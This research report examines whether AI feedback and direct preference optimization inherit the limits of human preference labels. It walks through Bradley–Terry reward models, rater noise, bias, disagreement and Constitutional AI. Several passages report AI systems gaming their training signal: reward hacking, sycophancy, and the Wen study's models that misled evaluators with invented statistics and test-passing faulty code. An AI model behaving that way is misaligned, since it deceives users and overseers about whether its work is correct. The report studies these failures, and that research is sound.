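# Do AI Feedback and Direct Preference Optimization Inherit the Limits of Human Preference Data?

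## The standard recipe and the two changes made to it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers two at a time, a second model learns to predict which one they will pick, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method standard for chatbots in 2022. Developers have since made two changes. They now use language models instead of people to make many of the comparisons. They also use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a second model or reinforcement learning. Human comparisons have well-known defects, and it is not obvious which of these defects each change removes.

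*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method on Atari games and simulated robots, before it was applied to language. The goal was to train behaviour that a person can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and picked the better one. A neural network learned to score clips in a way that matched their picks, and the robot or game player was trained to raise that score. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

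### The three stages

After earlier work on narrower tasks such as summarisation, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3 and a broad range of written instructions. Most later work starts from the three stages used to train the resulting model, InstructGPT.

One example can illustrate all of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes it from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. An older model answers only "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advises the user to check recent sources. The dataset labels GPT-4's answer as the better one. That answer is more accurate, but it is also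 longer and more cautious, and the label does not show which of these qualities led to the preference.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on a set of about 13,000 prompts. For the South African question, a contractor would write a correct reply in a suitable tone, and training would make the model more likely to produce similar text. This method is limited because someone has to write every example, and for qualities like politeness or safety there is often no single right answer. Comparing two answers is usually much easier than writing an ideal one.

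The second stage therefore uses comparisons to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The contractors ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one), and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI built the reward model by replacing the last layer of a fine-tuned language model with one that outputs a single number.

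Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. Then $\sigma(1.5 - 0.5) = 1/(1+0.37) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that raters will choose the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where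 the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. As in chess, only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction.

Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. For each pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31. If the reward model had put Zuma one point ahead instead, the loss would be 1.31, and training would correct the scores more.

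The formula assumes that each answer has one score, the same for every rater. It also rules out circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that real preferences break both assumptions.

Reinforcement learning is the third stage. Researchers call the language model here the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (OpenAI used one named proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the policy a little towards answers that score well. InstructGPT went through this loop with about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. On the South African question, the policy would come to write more answers like GPT-4's, because the reward model scores those higher. No person looks at the answers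 at this point. The objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy is $\pi$, and $D$ is the collection of prompts. The first term is the average score, where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from $D$ and the policy's answers to them. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from the first stage. The difference between the two models is measured by the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers and is zero when the models behave identically. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

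A small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference model. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the reference model does, the penalty on that answer is $0.1 \times \ln 1000 \approx 0.69$, which is less than a one-point gain in score.

The penalty is there because the reward model is a fitted approximation, reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards answers that score well because of the reward model's errors rather than their quality, a problem called reward hacking. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

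The recipe worked. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and even a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters beat it. But Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

### Who labels, and how labels become a model

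AI feedback replaces human labelers with a model and can leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant this way at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. A language model, called the AI judge, read two answers to a harmful prompt and picked the one that better fit a written principle. The full set of principles, on the order of ten, is called the constitution. RLHF with an AI judge in place of human raters is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the 2022 version, the judge supplied the labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied those for helpfulness.

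In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on AI labels alone, then asked human evaluators to compare the resulting policies with ones trained on human labels. The evaluators split evenly on summaries and chose the RLAIF policy in 52% of comparisons on helpful dialogue, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human labels, but much weaker evidence on whether they share the same defects, because the evaluators were also people. For example, if the AI labels and the evaluators both favor longer answers, this comparison will not reveal it.

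DPO leaves the labels unchanged and replaces the second and third stages with a single step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution to the objective above, which relates an answer's score to how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under the reference model. This lets the Bradley–Terry formula apply directly to the policy, so training becomes classification on a fixed set of preference pairs. For the South African pair, DPO raises the probability of the Ramaphosa answer relative to the Zuma answer, measured against the reference model. The policy generates no new answers during training. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

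A developer can make either change alone or both together. Making both has become easy because anyone can run DPO on UltraFeedback, a large public dataset of AI-generated feedback, without hiring raters or fitting a reward model.

| | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Human labels** | InstructGPT, by Ouyang and colleagues | The summarisation and dialogue models of Rafailov and colleagues |
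| **AI labels** | The RLAIF policies of Lee and colleagues | Models trained with DPO on UltraFeedback |

The table does not cover every training method. Lee and colleagues also tried having the judge grade each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no reward model. In mathematics and programming, where software can often check an answer, developers can reward correctness instead of using preferences. These checks measure only a narrow part of quality, so preference labels still matter for qualities such as helpfulness and tone.

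### Why developers made the changes

The plainest reason to use AI labels is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling with a language model was more than ten times cheaper than paying people. It is also faster. Developers who rely on human labels have to collect new ones each time they change the goal of training, whereas those who use a constitution can edit the text and run the judge again. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* policy memo of April 2023 added that crowdworkers no longer have to read potentially offensive outputs to label them.

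Bai and colleagues had two more reasons, both closer to the quality of the labels. Their earlier assistant often gave evasive replies to difficult questions, and they traced this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasion when the request was harmful. They also disliked the opacity of human labels. Nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and say what they add up to, but anyone can read ten principles. (Whether the judge applies the principles as a reader would expect is another matter.)

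In *Lecture 7* of his post-training course, Nathan Lambert also stresses cheaper and faster experiments, but argues that training on AI-generated data only worked once GPT-4-class models arrived. That seems too strong as a general rule. Lee and colleagues trained a small policy to summarise text using a judge no larger than the policy itself, and people preferred its summaries to those of the supervised starting point 68% of the time.

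The case for DPO was mostly about engineering. PPO has a reputation for instability and needs careful tuning. InstructGPT's version uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which estimates the expected reward. The policy also has to generate text throughout training, which is slow and takes a lot of compute. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it trains on existing text.

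DPO used the same preference data as RLHF with less computation, and Rafailov and colleagues presented it as optimising the same objective. The engineering reasons for adopting it don't suggest that the labels would be better.

### What it means for a limit to be inherited

In this report, a limit of human preference data is *inherited* if it would persist with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. Unlimited labels means as many as anyone could want from the source in use, whether a pool of raters or an AI judge with its instructions. Perfect optimisation means that training reaches the exact optimum of its stated objective. Anything still wrong under those conditions comes from what the labels measure or from the kind of model fitted to them, so more data and better algorithms won't fix it.

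In the South African pair, some raters will pick the Zuma answer by accident. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors in 2017 by assuming that raters choose at random 10% of the time. With enough labels, these errors do not hide which answer people favour, so they are not an inherited limit. But if raters favour long, cautious answers whether or not they are accurate, more labels only measure that bias more precisely. DPO does not correct it, because it fits the same labels, and an AI judge helps only if it does not share the bias.

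Liu and colleagues describe recent statistical work that makes a related distinction. It splits the performance gap between RLHF and DPO into statistical error, caused by too few samples, and representation error, caused by a model that cannot express the right answer. Of the two, only representation error can be an inherited limit as this report defines it, but the definition also covers labels that measure the wrong thing, which even a perfectly expressive model would reproduce.

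Raheja and Pochhi count two approximations in RLHF. The first turns comparisons into scores. The second relies on a reward model fitted to limited data to score answers unlike any in that data. They write that DPO removes the second and keeps the first. The first is clearly an inherited limit, since no number of labels will let a single score represent circular preferences. The second is not an inherited limit even in RLHF, because unlimited labels covering every possible answer would remove it. A DPO policy also has to extrapolate from a finite set of pairs, so removing the reward model may only move the problem to the policy.

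A limit that fails this test can still cause most of the problems in practice, because real datasets are finite. InstructGPT, for example, had only 33,000 ranked prompts.

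## What is wrong with human preference labels

Human preference labels can be wrong in four ways. A rater may pick the worse answer by accident, which is random error. Raters may share a systematic bias towards something that has little to do with quality, such as length. Some questions are too hard for any of the raters to judge. Raters may also disagree because they want different things from an answer. Collecting more labels corrects only random error, so AI feedback and DPO could inherit the other three problems.

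Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, write the contrast between error and bias as an equation. The feedback that rater $m$ gives on an answer is

$$r^{(m)} = R^* + b_m + \epsilon^{(m)}$$

where $R^*$ is the answer's true value, $b_m$ is the rater's systematic bias and $\epsilon^{(m)}$ is noise that averages to zero. Averaging over many raters removes only the noise. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that when a majority shares a bias, methods that find reliable raters by looking for consensus fail as well. The equation has no room for disagreement, since it assumes a single true value for everyone.

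*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the problems differently, into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could fix, and fundamental ones, which need a different method or an extra safeguard. It classifies careless mistakes and biased raters as tractable. The fundamental problems include tasks too hard for people to evaluate and the attempt to represent a diverse society with one reward function. Bias is tractable under this division because a developer can hire other raters or rewrite the instructions, but it still counts as an inherited limit.

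### Random error

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same rate among more qualified raters. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared long research reports written by AI systems. At least three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers had discarded the weak reports beforehand to make the comparisons close.

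Two people can differ because of random error or real disagreement, and such rates don't separate the two. Showing one person the same pair twice does. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it only slightly better. The scale also allowed "about the same", so some of the changes may be ties rather than reversals. Still, these people agreed with themselves no more often than InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other. The sample is small and the task unusual, but the result suggests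 that a good part of the difference between raters is random error.

If all labelling errors were random, voting would help a lot. Suppose every pair has one better answer, and each rater independently picks it with probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project that preceded InstructGPT, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which corresponds to $p \approx 0.83$. A majority of three such raters is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.92$, and should agree with a fourth rater of the same quality about 78% of the time. The project's result was close to this: taking the majority label of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. That doesn't prove the errors were random, because voting would have raised agreement in the same way if labellers and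 researchers had all liked longer summaries.

When labellers make random mistakes, even unlimited labels understate how strongly people favour an answer, though they still show which one people favour. Suppose 90% of people favour answer A, and everyone hits the wrong button 20% of the time. A then wins $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of the labels, and the score gap inferred by the Bradley–Terry model falls from 2.2 to 1.0. A developer who knows the error rate can correct for this, so it is only a minor inherited limit.

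Errors in preference labels can go unnoticed. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, after flipping some of its labels at random. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers in a model with 86 million parameters. Halving the gap in a model with 2 billion parameters took about 33%. But accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by less than one percentage point when Wu flipped 10% of the labels.

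### Systematic bias

Human raters have a well-documented bias towards answers that agree with the user. If a user writes that Jacob Zuma is surely still president, a rater may prefer an answer that agrees, perhaps because it feels more supportive. Training on such labels encourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined existing human preference data and found that raters tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

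Shapira and colleagues work out what this preference does to a trained model. They assume unlimited labels and exact optimisation, which are also the conditions that define an inherited limit. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer bear on which group ends up with the higher scores. For each of these, they take the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer, and then average:

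$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}} \mid x)}{1 - P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}} \mid x)}\right]$$

When the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, $B(x)$ equals the average score gap between the two groups. If $B(x)$ is positive, light optimisation against the reward model makes the policy more sycophantic. Under heavy optimisation, a few answers with extreme scores can reverse this effect.

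A small bias in the labels can produce a large bias in behaviour. Suppose that whenever raters compare an answer that agrees with a false belief to one that doesn't, they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. This gives a score gap of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the policy's odds of agreeing are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If the reference model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy agrees about 94% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, it agrees 27% of the time.

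The strength of raters' preferences matters, as well as how often they favour one side. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine of ten comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. Then $B(x)$ is slightly negative, and light optimisation reduces sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, so the reward signal favoured the truth on most prompts.

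These figures describe reward models, and a reward model's bias need not come from its raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long or assertive. But when Wu flipped half the labels at random, which leaves no information in them, the trained reward model still tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, against 0.16 with the original labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) also found that preference models favour features such as length and vagueness more than people do. So a developer who finds length bias in a reward model can't assume that all of it came from the human labels.

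Bias can also come from a false belief that raters share about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car turns out to be a mediocre driver, that label teaches it to take a road it can't handle. In the paper's human study, simple interventions to change people's beliefs about an agent's abilities also changed their preferences. The study did not involve chatbots, but a chatbot rater might similarly prefer a confident, specific answer because they assume the model knows its facts, and so train a less knowledgeable model to guess.

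### Judgments beyond the rater's competence

A rater can be careful and impartial and still not know which answer is right. Someone who hasn't followed South African politics can't tell whether Zuma or Ramaphosa is president without looking it up, and will probably choose between the answers by their tone and detail. Collecting more labels from such raters won't show which answer is right.

Wen and colleagues measured this gap and how RLHF affects it. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, answered a two-option question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could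 write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check the verdicts.

They trained the models with PPO on signals meant to resemble human judgment. For the passages, they used two reward models, one fitted to people's evaluations of such arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

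| Task and training signal | Evaluators' errors, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, evaluations of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. The trained models became better at arguing for wrong answers, for example with invented statistics. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed every test the evaluators thought of.

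Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the passage task never saw the passage. The policy saw only the beginning, which was too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. Because both models usually lacked the information needed to identify the correct answer, training could improve little besides persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model with a longer context window and supplied the full text, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

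They reran only the Chatbot Arena version, not the human study, and changed several things at once. With the newer model, they found no reward hacking even when they truncated the text again, although accuracy stayed near chance. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often lack information too. That fairly describes a rater who can't check an answer, but their paper did not mention the truncation, and few developers would train a model on questions it has no means of answering.

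The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to persuade when its training signal carries almost no information about correctness, but it is a poor guide to how often RLHF teaches this in practice. The evaluators' errors before RLHF measure the competence problem more directly. With three minutes and a financial incentive, they were wrong on more than 40% of the passage questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

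### Disagreement between people

Two raters who both know that Ramaphosa is president of South Africa may prefer different answers without either being mistaken. One wants just the name, while the other also wants advice to check recent sources. If 60% of raters prefer the longer answer, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a higher score for everyone. The score would be the same if every rater were undecided and chose the longer answer 60% of the time, so a reward model fitted to the pooled labels can't distinguish disagreement between raters from indecision within each rater.

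The experts in the study by Lv and colleagues agreed more on law and regulation (0.50) and science and technology (0.48) than on daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If clicking errors are about equally common in every topic, the difference must have another cause, and taste is the obvious candidate. Wu cites a separate finding that raters' preferences diverged for systematic reasons, rather than through random noise, in over 30% of examples.

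Some apparent disagreement arises because raters interpret the question differently. When asked which answer is more helpful, one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a developer should respond to this by rewriting the instructions. Repeating the comparison won't expose the problem, because a rater who always reads "helpful" in an unintended way would still answer consistently. Clearer instructions would not help with the two raters described earlier, who understand the question but want different answers.

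### Choices, preferences and rewards

All four flaws presuppose that raters have preferences, which the labels record well or badly. A deeper objection is that RLHF conflates choices, preferences and rewards. A choice is an act, such as clicking on answer A. A preference is an attitude that is supposed to explain the choice and outlast it. A reward is a number that an algorithm maximises.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces how the ideas behind RLHF came together. The link between preferences and numbers comes from economics. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single numerical scale can represent a person's preferences between gambles if those preferences obey certain rules of consistency. Reward in reinforcement learning comes from control theory and the study of animal learning, where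 the designer or the environment supplies the number. RLHF infers a preference from a click and a reward from that preference, and each step needs assumptions that the click alone does not justify.

Ghafouri and colleagues support this objection with evidence from psychology and survey research. People who are asked the same political question months apart often give nearly unrelated answers, which suggests that many had no opinion to report. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. For instance, they choose differently when a treatment's 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate.

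Wu tested whether people object when their preference labels are switched. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants did not object in 91% of these trials, and many praised the substituted text. One participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

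This result doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants no longer had the two answers side by side, and some gave reasons that fitted the answer they had actually chosen. They may have had sound preferences but remembered the unfamiliar text poorly. The experiment is still evidence against using raters' explanations to verify their labels.

A developer can accept much of this criticism and still use the labels, because they are a useful proxy if they favour the better answer more often than not. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that they probably do when one answer is clearly better, and they don't propose abandoning RLHF. InstructGPT's data also support this defence. Reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted other labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, only slightly below the 72.4% they reached for the labellers they had trained on. The models could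 not have done this if the choices had been largely arbitrary, so the labellers had something in common, though it could have been a shared bias as easily as a shared sense of quality.

The reply is weakest on questions of value, where there may be no clearly better answer for the proxy to indicate. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors would mostly have cancelled out, so these raters' errors were skewed in one direction, and a model trained on the full data would learn that skew.

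## How an AI judge produces preference labels

When an AI judge replaces human raters, developers decide what instructions it follows, how to turn its output into a label, and how to use that label in training. People still shape the result at most of these steps, even when nobody compares answers by hand.

### From two answers to a label

The simplest version, which Lee and colleagues describe in detail, uses a general-purpose language model as the judge, with no extra training for the task. They used Google's PaLM 2. The prompt began with instructions, either a sentence asking which answer was better or a page of definitions like those that human raters receive. A few solved examples could follow. The material to label came next, with the two answers numbered 1 and 2. The prompt ended with a phrase such as "Preferred Summary=", so that the natural next word was one of the two numbers.

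A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Suppose the judge sees the South African question with the Ramaphosa answer listed first, and assigns 72% to "1" and 8% to "2". Rescaling these two numbers to add up to 1 gives 0.9 for the Ramaphosa answer and 0.1 for the Zuma answer.

The order of the answers can sway the judge. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two answers, their largest judge chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so in 56%. They therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the Ramaphosa answer gets 0.9 when listed first and 0.7 when listed second, its final label is 0.8. A judge whose choice depended only on position would produce a label of 0.5, which gives no information about which answer is better.

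The judge can also write out its reasons before choosing. With short instructions, this raised its agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding solved examples did not help on that task. With detailed instructions, eight examples cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

Voting reduces random error among human raters, but it did not improve the AI judge's agreement with human labels. Lee and colleagues sampled several written rationales per pair and averaged the verdicts. Using 16 samples instead of 4 changed agreement by at most 0.4 percentage points, and every setting they tried did worse than a single rationale made of the model's most likely words. Averaging more samples should have helped if the judge's mistakes were independent from one sample to the next, so most of the remaining disagreement must come from consistent errors by the judge or from noise in the human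 labels.

The labels then train a reward model in almost the usual way. The difference is that each label is a probability $p$ and not a simple choice, so the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\big[\,p \log \sigma(d) + (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)\,\big]$$

where $d$ is the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = p$. A label of 0.8 therefore asks for a score gap of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, whereas a simple choice would keep pushing the two scores apart.

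A label of 0.8 from an AI judge means that the model put 80% of its probability on that answer, whereas the same label from human raters would mean that 80% of them preferred it. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, the judge could still assign the more popular answer a probability well above 60%. The reward model would then learn a larger gap between the answers than the human votes justify.

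Reward models trained on AI labels also tend to generalise poorly, according to Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Curriculum-RLAIF*. They attribute this to noisy labels, answers unlike those in the training data, and pairs too difficult for the reward model to learn from. To address this, they build pairs of varying difficulty and train the reward model on them in a planned order.

### Constitutional AI

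Bai and colleagues used a judge of this kind in *Constitutional AI*, but they first had the model correct its own answers. They started with an assistant trained on human comparisons to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers ask the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking. They repeated this cycle four times per prompt, drawing one of 16 written principles at random each time, and fine-tuned a fresh model on the revised answers.

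The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

In the next phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge compared them in a multiple-choice question. Each question included one of 16 principles, again drawn at random. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label came from the probabilities the judge assigned to options A and B. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train a single reward model. Reinforcement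 learning then proceeded as in RLHF.

When this judge was asked to reason first, it had usually settled on one option by the end of its reasoning, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues fixed this by forcing every such label into the range from 40% to 60%. That limits the target score gap for a pair to $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, so the judge determines which answer wins but has little effect on the margin.

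Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of using AI labels. The workers who produced the human labels had been told simply to pick the more harmless answer, and they had often rewarded evasion. For the final evaluation, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were harmless. The principles could reflect this new preference, but the human labels had been collected before the instructions changed. Some of the advantage therefore probably came from better instructions, and human raters who followed them might also have produced better labels.

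### Scores and rubrics in place of comparisons

When Lee and colleagues had the judge score answers from 1 to 10 in place of a reward model, they took the average of the ten numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the judge assigns 50% probability to a score of 8, 30% to 9 and 20% to 6, the answer scores 7.9. The scores are then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Because the judge scores the policy's current answers, direct scoring avoids a weakness of reward models, which are trained on answers from an earlier version of the policy and become less reliable as the policy changes. In a summarization test with a small judge, human evaluators preferred direct scoring to the reward-model version 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. However, direct scoring requires running the judge throughout training.

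Scores and comparisons do not always agree. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that the ratings of two answers conflicted with a direct comparison of them in 60% of cases, for human and AI raters alike.<br>

Many of the conflicts in *Peering Through Preferences* probably involve two answers with equal ratings, because raters answering at random, with no ties allowed, would conflict only half the time. Even so, switching from comparisons to scores changes what the policy learns from.

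A single score also hides what the judge was looking for. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the judge a checklist for each prompt, called a rubric. The judge decides whether the answer meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that item and 0 if not. A rubric for the South African question might give 1.0 for naming Ramaphosa, 0.9 for not presenting a former president as the current one, and 0.3 for advising the user to check recent sources. GPT-4's answer would score 1, "Cyril Ramaphosa" alone would score $1.9/2.2 \approx 0.86$, and "Jacob Zuma" would score 0. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. This version worked slightly better in most of their tests.

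Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| An AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
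| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

AI-written rubrics matched human-written ones, but only when the model writing them could see a reference answer. Much of the expertise therefore came from whoever wrote that answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the trained models, so any consistent misreading of medical text would have raised scores in both places. *Judging the Judges* (2026) observes that later research has focused on improving the rubrics and paid much less attention to the judge. Its method trains on the combined verdicts of several judges.

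### Where people still come in

None of these methods removes human judgment. They move it from individual comparisons to other parts of the process.

| Method | Written guidance | The judge's earlier training | Prompts | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 16 principles and some worked examples | Mostly text prediction; the version that reasons first had also learned from human helpfulness labels | Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 harmful prompts; a model wrote 140,335 more | Crowdworkers compare answers |
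| Off-the-shelf judge, Lee and colleagues | Rating instructions, sometimes with hand-picked examples | Instruction tuning, without reinforcement learning | Reddit posts and crowdworkers' conversations | Human raters |
| Direct scoring, Lee and colleagues | Instructions for a 1–10 scale | The same | The same | Human raters |
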